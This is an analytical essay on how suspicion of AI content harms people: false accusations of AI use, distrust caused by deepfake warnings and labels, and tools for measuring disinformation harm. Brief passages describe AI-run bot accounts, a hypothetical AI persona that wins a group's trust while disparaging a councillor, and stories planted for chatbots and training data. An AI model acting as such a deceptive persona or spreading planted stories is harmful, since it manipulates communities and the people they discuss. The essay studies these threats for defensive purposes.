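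*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes online communities for commissioned art where artists suspected of using AI draw live to prove their ability. This takes an honest artist time and only restores the reputation she had before. Participants complained that an artist could still cheat off camera, and one suggested watching artists in person. The researchers conclude that artists increasingly have to authenticate themselves as well as their work.

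Being accused of using AI may be especially galling for artists because many refuse to use it. Most of the 378 professionals surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly opposed it. The study also cites earlier research, based on social media posts, in which artists said that suspicions that their art was AI-generated had increased distrust of artists.

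### "You're a bot"

Dina's neighbour accused her without checking anything, but many people do check first. Tuğrulcan Elmas's *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed more than a million checks that the public made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a free service that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated.

When people checked whether an account was a bot, they mostly chose established, busy accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or something they were promoting. Dina would fit this pattern if she posted about the council every day. These accounts differed from the usual stereotype of a bot, which is a new account with a string of digits in its name. The typical account checked was almost four years old, compared with two years for Twitter accounts in general, and had nearly four times as many followers. Names with long strings of digits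 were hardly more common than usual.

Accounts that many people suspected of being bots had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them later, so the suspicions had some basis. A private check doesn't harm a genuine user, who never learns about it, but a public accusation can. Earlier research that Elmas cites found that Twitter users increasingly called people bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. Calling someone a bot also gives the accuser an excuse not to answer them.

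*You are a Bot!* (2023), the first large study of these accusations, called for research on how they affect the people accused. There still seems to be no good measure of how many genuine users post less or leave after being accused. Botometer's records also end in mid-2023, before fluent AI-written replies became common, so they provide little evidence about people who, like Dina, are accused because they write tidy paragraphs.

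### Who gets accused

In 2023, researchers found that detectors often classified essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. That finding still comes up in almost every argument about detectors, but it predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison of 16 detection systems in which English learners' essays were still more likely to be labeled AI-generated.

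*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tests for a similar bias against autistic people. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, the detector is obsolete, and not everyone on those forums is autistic, so this is weak evidence about current tools. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

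Even with an unbiased detector, accusations can be biased if people choose whom to check. All the authors at the centre of the 2026 prize scandals were nonwhite, and Wakatama called their treatment racism. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and that newcomers are at greater risk because they have no established style to point to.

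The Caine Prize goes only to African writers, so anyone who checks its winners for AI use can only accuse African writers. To find out whether suspicion is biased, we would need to know how many other prizes journalists checked as closely, and nobody seems to have counted. The survey of teenagers is better evidence of unequal treatment because it asked students in every group, but it relies on their own reports that the accusations were false.

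### Checking without condemning

Some suspicion is reasonable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research on 14,419 self-published novels, which found that books with a lot of detected AI text, none of which disclosed it, took top sales ranks from books without any. Honest novelists therefore lose money if readers never question who wrote a book. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, but fact-checkers deliberately look for suspicious material, so the share in an ordinary feed is probably much lower.

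The literary prize cases suggest how to investigate without ruining innocent people. A detector result can justify asking for drafts, but it shouldn't decide the outcome. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing anyone based on a detector alone. The Commonwealth organisers reviewed all the regional winners instead of only Nazir, which limits the effect of any prejudice about whom to check. According to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, the Caine Prize now asks publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI and is issuing a policy on it. Clear rules matter most for people like the 128 students who had only their grammar corrected.

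Keeping an allegation private until somebody has examined the evidence would also help. Kundizeza spent the whole month of his investigation under public suspicion.

Drafts can't clear every student who is wrongly flagged. If 40 of the 45 have drafts to show, the other five may have written by hand or saved over the same file. A teacher could ask those five to explain their essays in person, though a nervous student may do badly.

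No committee will investigate Dina's post, and there is little need for one to, because a neighbour can point out errors in her figures for the council's accounts without first working out who wrote them.

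## When warnings and labels increase distrust

Suppose the people who run Marsh's town forum respond to the bots and the fake bribe video by putting a notice above every political clip, warning users that AI can now make anyone appear to say anything. The warning is true. Lena reads it just before she plays the recording of Pike, and decides not to believe he is guilty. If she would have believed the recording without the notice, the notice has done harm without deceiving her.

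A good warning should reduce people's belief in false items without reducing their belief in true ones.

### General warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a notice much like the forum's in two experiments in 2020. They warned some participants, in a notice above a clip, that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. They didn't tell anyone that the clip was fake.

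In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the original recording and half saw a deepfake version. Among those who saw the deepfake, 24% of people who hadn't been warned thought it was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who had. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the original by 0.73. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the warning didn't help people tell the versions apart.

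The warning could hardly have helped people tell the deepfake from the real video, because the researchers had made the deepfake by putting the actor's own face over footage of himself. People who saw no warning couldn't distinguish the two versions either.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip might well have surprised them. Of those who saw the warning, 35% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Although the warning about deepfakes was true, it also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

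Participants may have taken the warning as a hint about the clip, since people naturally wonder why a warning is there. Someone who read an article about deepfakes last week gets no such hint, and the experiments didn't test how quickly the effect fades. But the forum's notice appears in the same place as the warning in the experiments.

Too much suspicion can also lead to false accusations. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". We don't know whether he had read any warnings about deepfakes.

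### Fact-checks, tips and news about misinformation

Most people see general messages about misinformation more often than they see a notice above a video. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of general message on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Each kind of message had a standard version and a version intended to do less damage to belief in true claims.

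The table gives the American results, in points on the accuracy scale and compared with a control group.

| Message | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focusing on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check focusing on the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
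| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News coverage explaining that misinformation isn't widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. But the first fact-check in the table also reduced belief in true claims, by about a third as much as it reduced belief in false ones. If disbelieving a true claim is as bad as believing a false one, that fact-check does more harm than good for a reader who sees more than about three true claims for every false one. For news coverage without context, the break-even point is close to one true claim for every false one. Hoes and colleagues think most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

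In Poland, fact-checks that focused on the claim itself reduced belief in true claims by 0.16 points, while those that focused on the speaker had no significant effect on it. Claim-focused fact-checks may therefore have looked safer in the United States only by chance. News coverage without context made Polish participants worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, none of the messages had a significant effect.

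When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. A single post probably does little lasting damage, but many people see posts like these every week.

### Alarm about disinformation

Warnings can also change what people think of their political system. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarmist article about disinformation. Another read a balanced article that described the same research but added studies showing that online disinformation had limited reach and influence. The third read nothing.

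People who read neither article rated made-up news as a problem for the country at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The alarmist article raised this rating by 0.17 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarmist article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for restrictions on online speech by the same amount. The balanced article had neither effect. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system of government.

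The effects on satisfaction and speech restrictions were small and only just statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to accumulate as people read more alarming articles. That is plausible, but the effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States disappeared within a week, which suggests that these might fade too.

Wanting tighter rules isn't necessarily a harm either, because someone who learns of a real danger may reasonably want protection from it. It becomes a harm if the article exaggerated the danger and readers gave up some freedom to publish for protection they didn't need.

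A balanced article can also mislead people if its evidence is out of date. The reassuring studies in this one dated from 2019 and 2020, before generative AI was widely available. A journalist writing today could use more recent figures from Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. They judged that 66 of their 112 suspected AI fakes had little or no potential to cause specific harm and that the other 46 had substantive potential. Giving readers only one of those numbers would make the problem look much smaller or larger than it is. The journalist should also mention that fact-checkers look for suspicious material.

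### Labels on AI-generated content

A label can be more precise than a general warning because it applies to a single item. But readers may take the label "AI-generated", which describes how a picture was made, as a judgment on the accompanying story. For example, they might distrust a charity's accurate report about flooding because the picture illustrating it has that label.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less willing to believe or share the posts, even when the claims in them were true. In an experiment with 433 readers, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing that AI had written a science text made correct texts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

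Labels don't always make messages less persuasive, though. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, and found that the messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

Labels can also affect items that don't have one. If some AI images carry a label, people may assume that unlabelled images are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which was "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants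 then rated how likely it was that each event had really happened.

Both labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, with a rise of 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for AI images. The rise for unlabelled AI images could easily be due to chance. This is a good result by the double test, since people believed the labelled fakes less and the genuine photographs slightly more. The study was too small to establish that labelling raises belief in genuine photographs more than in unlabelled fakes.

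AI labels could also make false stories with real photographs more believable. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Even a platform that detected AI perfectly would not label an old photograph with a false caption. In places like Sudan, where most false material is text or real footage taken out of context, this effect could matter more than the AI fakes that the platform misses.

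Labels on AI images also do little to restore trust in a genuine photograph that people already suspect. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality were about ten percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when the photograph was authentic. Part of this association may arise because people who already think little of an outlet are more likely to suspect its photographs.

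### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes to viewers. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Special disclosure rules apply to satire and art.

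If a rival's election campaign had published the fake video of Marsh, the campaign would have had to label it. A resident who made it as a prank wouldn't have to, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The forum wouldn't have a duty under Article 50 either, since it only carries what other people post.

The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels as one way to do so. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube use labels. The researchers collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated content that still carried standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled 61% of it.

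The German experiment gives a rough idea of whether labelling 33% of deepfakes is enough. Suppose a platform shows 100 deepfakes and labels 33. If each label lowers belief in its image by 0.09, belief falls by about 3 points in total. If belief in each of the other 67 rises by 0.019, that adds about 1.3 points, so the labels do more good than harm. The break-even point is about 17 labels per 100 deepfakes. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled images doesn't depend on how many labels people see, which nobody has established.

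Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that labels reduced engagement, especially with emotional posts. People who label their own content honestly may therefore lose engagement, which gives creators who want attention a reason to leave the label off.

### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

Some platforms also show users an AI system's prediction of whether a story is true. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when many people see the same prediction and can also read each other's judgements.

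Suppose the forum's software wrongly marks the recording of Pike as fake. Users know the software is right 80% of the time and their own first impressions are right 70% of the time. The first listener thinks the recording sounds genuine. Her impression favours "genuine" by 7 to 3, but the software's label favours "fake" by 4 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% probability, that the recording is fake, so she comments that it is fake.

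She would have written the same comment if the recording had sounded fake to her, so the next listener can't learn from it what she heard. He is in the same position and follows the software too. After 200 comments, the thread contains 200 verdicts but only one piece of evidence, the software's mistake. Lena may think that 200 people independently recognised a fake.

In this model, people stop using their own information once they think the software is at least as accurate as they are, even if it isn't.

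If listeners think the software is right only 60% of the time, the first listener relies on her own impression. But later listeners soon stop relying on theirs. If the first comment agrees with the software, everyone afterwards follows it. If the first two comments both disagree with the software, everyone afterwards follows those comments instead.

A crowd that always follows the software accepts its mistakes along with its correct verdicts. If people whose own impressions are right 70% of the time treat the software as weak evidence, the crowd keeps 89% of the correct verdicts and corrects 62% of the mistakes. When the software is right 80% of the time, this more sceptical crowd is right 83% of the time, so it does better than a crowd that always follows. When the software is right 90% of the time, the sceptical crowd is right 86% of the time, so always following is better.

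Lu and colleagues applied their model to an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people took turns judging news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions about 51.5%, so fully rational participants would have followed the AI every time. Instead, the average participant gave the AI half as much weight as their own impression. That was still as much weight as they gave three or four earlier participants' judgements, or about six if they saw the AI's verdict first. About a fifth of participants gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough for them to follow it regardless.

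One remedy is to show different users independent AI predictions. In simulations where people trusted a strong AI too much, the crowd went from correcting none of the AI's mistakes to correcting about 97% of them. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because different AI models can make the same mistake. Another remedy is to call in an expert when a crowd takes a long time to agree, but this doesn't help if everyone follows the software immediately. The forum could at least tell readers that the commenters had already seen the software's verdict.

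### Warnings that pass the double test

Warnings work best when they are specific and accurate. American participants became better at telling true claims from false ones after reading fact-checks, and German participants believed labelled AI images less without losing trust in genuine photographs. The short lessons that Geissler and colleagues tested also helped people recognise deepfake images without reducing trust in real ones.

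Even a specific warning can create unwarranted distrust if it is wrong. Hameleers and Marquart showed people in the Netherlands specific but false fact-checks, which made a genuine video less credible. An automatic label can do the same if software mistakenly applies it to a real recording.

One of the researchers behind a study of political deepfakes writes in The Conway Daily Sun that two other approaches, written information and interactive games, both helped people spot the fakes. That is encouraging, but we also need to know whether the same people went on to reject more genuine videos.

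AI labels need a clear definition. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a study in which the label made people sceptical only if they got no definition or a "strong" one. The researchers concluded that people assume AI wrote the whole article when the label is not defined. The EU's voluntary code of practice may help. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* reports that it offers separate icons for deepfakes, fully AI-generated content and partly AI-generated content, though readers would have to learn what the icons mean.

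People may trust unlabelled items too much even when they know how the labelling works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on fact-checking labels in which this effect persisted after participants learned how the labelling worked. Labelling true items works better. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "Verified" labels on headlines counteracted the extra trust in unlabelled ones.

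The forum could therefore replace its general notice with two specific ones. Below the video of Marsh, it could write that the video is AI-generated and that she took no envelope. Below the recording of Pike, it could write that someone who was in the room has confirmed it. This takes more work than putting the same notice above every clip, because somebody has to check each clip first.

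## Measuring harm from content already in circulation

The forum can put a correction under the video of Marsh and still not know how much damage the video did. Investigators and fact-checkers have several tools for estimating this kind of damage, but the terminology varies. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares such tools and notes that some refer to "effect" and others to "degree" or "effectiveness". To be useful in Marsh's case, a tool must have room to record what Owen and the teenagers did, since they didn't need to believe the video to do it.

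### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed rating influence operations by how far they spread. He developed the idea in a chapter of a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Investigators assign a campaign to one of six categories based on how many platforms carry it and how many communities see it. Newspapers and celebrities count as platforms too. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from the same place, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper.

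In a hypothetical campaign, someone makes a fake video of Marsh announcing that the council will flood the public library and fill it with penguins. Nobody believes the video, but it still spreads.

| Category | What puts a campaign there | The penguin video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The maker posts it in a Facebook group for people who dislike the council |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Members of the group also post it on X and TikTok, where only other members share it |
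| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Football fans and parents' groups pass it around as a joke |
| 4 | Coverage in mainstream media | Every national newspaper runs a story about the ridiculous fake |
| 5 | Sharing by a celebrity, politician or other prominent person | A comedian reposts it to three million followers |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a credible risk of one | People in penguin costumes force the council to abandon a meeting |

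The video gets the top rating, a six, even though nobody believed it. Audience reactions can therefore raise the rating, which is an advantage over a persuasion score. But the video would also get a six if half the country had believed it. The rating shows that the video spread widely and that something happened as a result, but not whether people were fooled.

The newspaper stories may not belong in Category Four. Nimmo's 2022 chapter describes this category as uncritical reporting by mainstream media, but adds that the reports don't have to endorse the campaign's claims, because what matters is that new audiences hear them. Every newspaper said the penguin video was fake, so investigators could disagree about whether to leave it in Category Three or move it to Category Four. In a clearer example from Nimmo, the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in a 2017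 article about the backlash against Starbucks' decision to hire refugees. Readers had no warning that the tweets were fake.

The scale can also give a low rating to content that does serious harm. The sexual images of Riya circulated among students, friends and relatives, so they would probably have reached only Category One or Two, yet they put her education at risk. This is a reason not to use the scale as a general measure of harm, though it isn't a fair criticism of Nimmo, who designed it for influence operations.

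Nimmo says his Breakout Scale measures *potential* impact. It helps investigators, who often have to decide on incomplete evidence which of two campaigns to look into first. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) says they can use it without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people a campaign targets. Nimmo reasons that a campaign can't affect people who never see its content. This makes sense for persuasion but not for general suspicion, since a headline about bots was enough to make Dina doubt her neighbours.

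His advice does take account of publicity. He suggests that investigators who find a Category Three campaign may do best to tell only the platforms at first, in case news coverage turns it into a Category Four. The bots on Marsh's town forum show how this could happen. They posted on only one forum, which is Category One, but if a local paper counts as mainstream media, the headline "Bots flood town forum" moved them to Category Four while the forum was deleting most of them.

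Nimmo recommends rating individual moments in long campaigns. He put one Spamouflage video from November 2020 in Category Two. Its headline was missing most of its spaces, and the Twitter accounts that shared it all had cartoon cats as profile pictures. Another Spamouflage video was a Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Averaging the two ratings would obscure how much further the second video spread.

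OpenAI has used the scale since at least 2024, when *AI and Covert Influence Operations* put none of five operations above Category Two. Two years later it put Dark Clark in Category Five. That rating doesn't distinguish outlets that repeated the campaign's claims from officials and fact-checkers who rejected them. Investigators could add a letter to the number, such as B if the people spreading the content seem to believe it, D if they are debunking it and M if they are mocking it. The newspaper stories about the penguins would then be 4D and the comedian's post 5M. This would take little extra work, because investigators have to read the stories anyway.

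### Operations that don't need to go viral

Some operators of influence campaigns care more about gaining the trust of a small audience than about reaching a large one. In 2025 Anthropic banned someone who had used Claude to run more than a hundred social media bot accounts that promoted paying clients' political narratives. Anthropic said such operations called for new ways to evaluate "relationship building and community integration", alongside the Breakout Scale.

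*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, takes up that suggestion. Its framework adds individual conversations between people and AI, the integration of fake personas into communities, and information held in AI models.

A hypothetical AI persona called Carol shows why integration matters. She joins the chat group of the town's allotment society, and for a year she gives its forty members good advice about slugs and occasionally mentions that Marsh can't be trusted. Nothing she writes leaves the group, so she stays in Category One. An investigator who counted how many members confide in her or ask for her opinion would take her much more seriously.

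Those questions could also help predict how the members will react when they find out about Carol. If they barely noticed her, they probably won't care much. If she was the person they turned to when a parent died, they may be slow to welcome the next newcomer. A measure of how well a fake persona has settled into a group may therefore give some warning of the distrust that will follow its exposure, even though it is meant to measure influence that depends on nobody finding out.

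A less obvious thing to measure is the information held in models. An operator could publish the bribery story on a hundred websites that hardly anyone reads, hoping that chatbots will repeat it. An investigator who counted only the websites' readers would think the operation had failed. For simulated campaigns, Schroeder suggests a similar distinction between content that reaches people, for example through feeds and searches, and content that reaches machines. Operators can target both the material that chatbots search and the datasets that developers use for training.

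If residents later learn that a chatbot repeated a planted story about Marsh, some may stop believing its correct answers about the council. Others may start checking its answers, which would be an improvement. Investigators would have to return after residents learn about the story and ask how they reacted.

All three additions are about how an operation gains influence, not what people do once they discover it. The paper's stated ideal is that people can "distill information accurately", which mainly concerns deception. But it also aims to find ways to quantify harm, and a follow-up with the allotment society would fit that aim well.

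### The Full Fact model

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues tried to judge harm more directly. They sorted their 112 suspected AI fakes using a model that draws on an earlier study of 250 false claims. Fact-checkers answer four questions in order, using 14 points of evidence that include the size of the audience and how credible people found the claim. If any answer is no, they conclude that the item has little or no potential for specific harm.

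| Question | Items ruled out | Items left | Example of an item ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim false in a way that matters? | 17 | 95 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in US custody |
| Would acting on it have serious consequences? | 19 | 76 | A picture of a supercar that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | 52 | A video of a cruise ship dumping human waste at sea |
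| Are the believers able and motivated to act on it? | 6 | 46 | A video of Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people outside its path |

The belief question ruled out 24 of the 76 items that reached it. It might also have ruled out some of the first 36, but the fact-checkers had stopped assessing those before asking it. So 24 probably understates how many of the fakes had few believers.

The cruise ship video had more than 1.8 million views, and the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical. The cruise companies would have suffered substantial damage only if thousands of people had changed their behaviour, and there was no sign that they had. The model's answer is sensible if lost customers are the only concern.

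The fact-checkers' questions work less well for Marsh's case. If everyone knows that the bribery video is fake, it passes the first two questions, because the claim is false and could end her career if people believed it. It fails the third because nobody believes it, so the fact-checkers never reach the fourth, which is about whether people are able and motivated to act on the content. That question fits the teenagers, who could get envelopes and were motivated to wave them at her.

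Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recognise that AI fakes can encourage abuse by ridiculing people. They say harm requires belief only "in most cases", and they count people as believing a claim if they think it is likely enough to be true to act on it. The fake picture of the Bondi Beach survivor passed all four questions.

Still, a better third question might be "Do enough people believe it, or use it against someone?" One objection is that every joke about a politician would then qualify, leaving fact-checkers with too much to check. The model's definition of harm is already a partial safeguard, because it requires a substantial injury that others can verify and excludes passing fear or anger. Fact-checkers could also require evidence of threats or repeated abuse before accepting an item on the new ground. They could look for this evidence in the replies, which they already read to judge whether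 people believe a claim.

### Counting distrust by assumption

The model has a separate category for wider damage, the "broad disinformation effect". Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found this effect in 94 of the 112 items, reasoning that every substantially false item gives the public another reason to distrust information. The cruise ship video can therefore fall into this category even though it fails the belief test.

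This partly includes the harm that Lena's doubts do, but nobody measured a change in trust for any of the 94 items. Each item counts because of what it claims, regardless of how anyone reacted, so a fake with 2,000 views counts as much as one with two million. The paper cites other research to support the general idea, including a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that linked feeling disinformed to lower compliance with COVID-19 guidance. This research is a reason to take the effect seriously, but it doesn't show how much any one fake contributed.

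The rule may also exclude items that should count. It leaves out the picture of Maduro because the picture gave people a broadly correct idea of what had happened to him. But someone who discovers that a news picture was AI-generated may trust the next one less, even if the story was true. People who believe a fake and never find out have no new reason to distrust anything. Whether a fake reduces trust probably depends more on whether people discover that it is fake than on how false it is.

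Distrust is also hard to trace to a single item. Lena may have seen thirty fakes before the one of Marsh. Wanless suggests that following patterns across the whole information environment may reveal more than studying one campaign at a time. To measure distrust this way, researchers could ask the same people every few months to judge a mix of genuine and fake clips. They would learn whether people were rejecting more genuine clips, but would still struggle to say which fakes were responsible.

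### Large audiences and small ones

The Full Fact data show that widely viewed content doesn't necessarily cause harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. Many people believed the hurricane video, but most of them were far from the hurricane. People in Dubai who saw a fake picture of the Burj Khalifa on fire knew it was false, and people elsewhere who believed it could do little in response.

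Content can do harm even with a small audience if that audience includes the right person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa changed the country's health policy after learning of a false theory that HIV didn't cause AIDS. Few other South Africans had heard of the theory. Harm from audience reactions can also depend on who sees the content. A fake that only Marsh's employer sees may harm her more than one that amuses a million strangers.

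An AI-generated video in the sample falsely showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK, a rival party. It had only around 2,000 views, but the media discussed it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions on 3 December 2025, more than a month after Full Fact had published a check calling it fake. If the video had been part of an influence operation, an investigator using the Breakout Scale could have rated it highly for that attention alone, while one who only counted views would have seen little sign of interest.

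### What the sample leaves out

The 112 items aren't a random sample of AI fakes. They come from checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, and Full Fact chooses claims partly because they are spreading widely or could hurt people. It also gets some claims from a programme for checking Facebook and Instagram posts, so the sample leans towards those platforms. Of the 112 items, 46 (41%) have the potential for specific harm, but that percentage may not hold for all AI fakes.

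The checks confirmed AI involvement in only 33 cases and found it almost certain in another 13. In some of the rest, a human impersonator might have recorded the voice.

A more serious limit for studying harm through audience reaction is that every item in the sample was false in some way. Such a sample excludes a genuine photograph that people wrongly dismiss as AI-generated, however much the dismissal hurts the people in it. It would exclude the recording of Pike for the same reason.

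The answers also depend on who applies the model. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that it requires complex judgements, which could lead to inconsistent results. Full Fact had reviewers check the findings to try to prevent this. Such checks can't show whether the predicted harms happened, which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say would take further research to establish.

### Mining posts and comments

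Researchers can look for complaints about harm that has already happened instead of predicting harm. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 forums down to their 575,000 posts about harms from AI. The model then recorded details such as who was affected and how serious the writer seemed to think the harm was. This method can find harm to people who have nothing to do with a fake. For example, a student wrongly accused of using AI might post about it, but Full Fact's sample would not include her.

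This method would still miss many reactions. Rowe and colleagues excluded all comments because their data included only some of them, and comments are where people usually jeer at or accuse each other. They also excluded posts of fewer than 50 words and general complaints about "bots" that didn't mention an AI capability. "Nice try, ChatGPT", the reply to Dina's post about the accounts, would be excluded both as a comment and for being only three words long.

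The language model also misclassified some posts. The researchers checked 100 by hand, 50 that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their figures imply that 35 of the accepted posts were about AI harms and that one of the rejected posts should have been accepted. At that rate, the model wrongly accepted about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection, though a later stage of sorting should remove some of them. If it also wrongly rejected one in 50 of the roughly five million other posts, it missed about 100,000, but that estimate is very rough because it relies on a single post.

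The model was least accurate at identifying who had used the AI, which it got right in 67% of the cases checked. This matters for false accusations, where the dispute is over whether anyone used AI at all.

Even perfectly sorted posts wouldn't show what the public believes. Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and that posts may not match what their writers think. Some posts may themselves be AI-generated. The researchers treat the posts as early warnings that need further investigation, which seems right.

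Comments are an especially poor guide to belief because people who spot a fake may be more likely to comment. Imagine that 100,000 people watch a video and 30,000 believe it. If one in a thousand believers comments and five in a thousand sceptics do, there will be 30 comments from believers and 350 from sceptics. Sceptics would then write 92% of the comments even though 30% of viewers were fooled. Many people could likewise have believed the cruise ship video without this showing in the replies, and the model would then have ruled out an item that deceived a lot of people.

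Comments are much better evidence of abuse than view counts. Researchers can count threats against Marsh without knowing whether the people who wrote them believed the video. They do need a comparison, since politicians get abuse anyway. Suppose Marsh usually gets 12 abusive comments a week and gets 90 in the week after the video, while another councillor who voted for the same unpopular budget goes from 10 to 15. If Marsh's total would otherwise have risen by five as well, the video accounts for about 73 of her 90 abusive comments. The estimate would be wrong if something else that week drew abuse to Marsh.

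### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What raises the result | How a reaction can register | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmo's Breakout Scale | More platforms, communities and prominent people spreading the content | Mockery and debunking can both raise the category | Whether people believed the content, and serious harm within a small group |
| The framework in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* | Influence through conversations, communities or AI models | Investigators could return after exposure and ask people how they responded | Distrust that begins when people discover the operation |
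| The model used by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Serious falsehood, enough believers, and believers who can and may want to act | Distrust counts by assumption in the broad disinformation effect | Abuse by people who know that the content is fake |
| Post mining by Rowe and colleagues | More posts describing harm from AI | People can describe a reaction that hurt them | Short replies, and people who say nothing |

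None of these tools would easily connect the video of Marsh with what Pike gained from it a month later. Researchers could look for that connection in the replies to the genuine recording. If 60 out of 400 say something like "another fake, same as the Marsh one", we would know that the earlier video had given at least some people a reason, or an excuse, to dismiss this one. Some of the 60 would probably have defended Pike anyway, so researchers would also want to compare these replies with those to similar recordings from before the fake video of Marsh.

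## Testing models for reaction-mediated harm before release

Researchers can count hostile replies to the video of Marsh only after the model that made it is in public use. Its developer might have wanted to know before release whether such fakes lead people to harass the person shown or to dismiss genuine recordings. There is no standard test for this, but several existing proposals could include one with fairly small changes.

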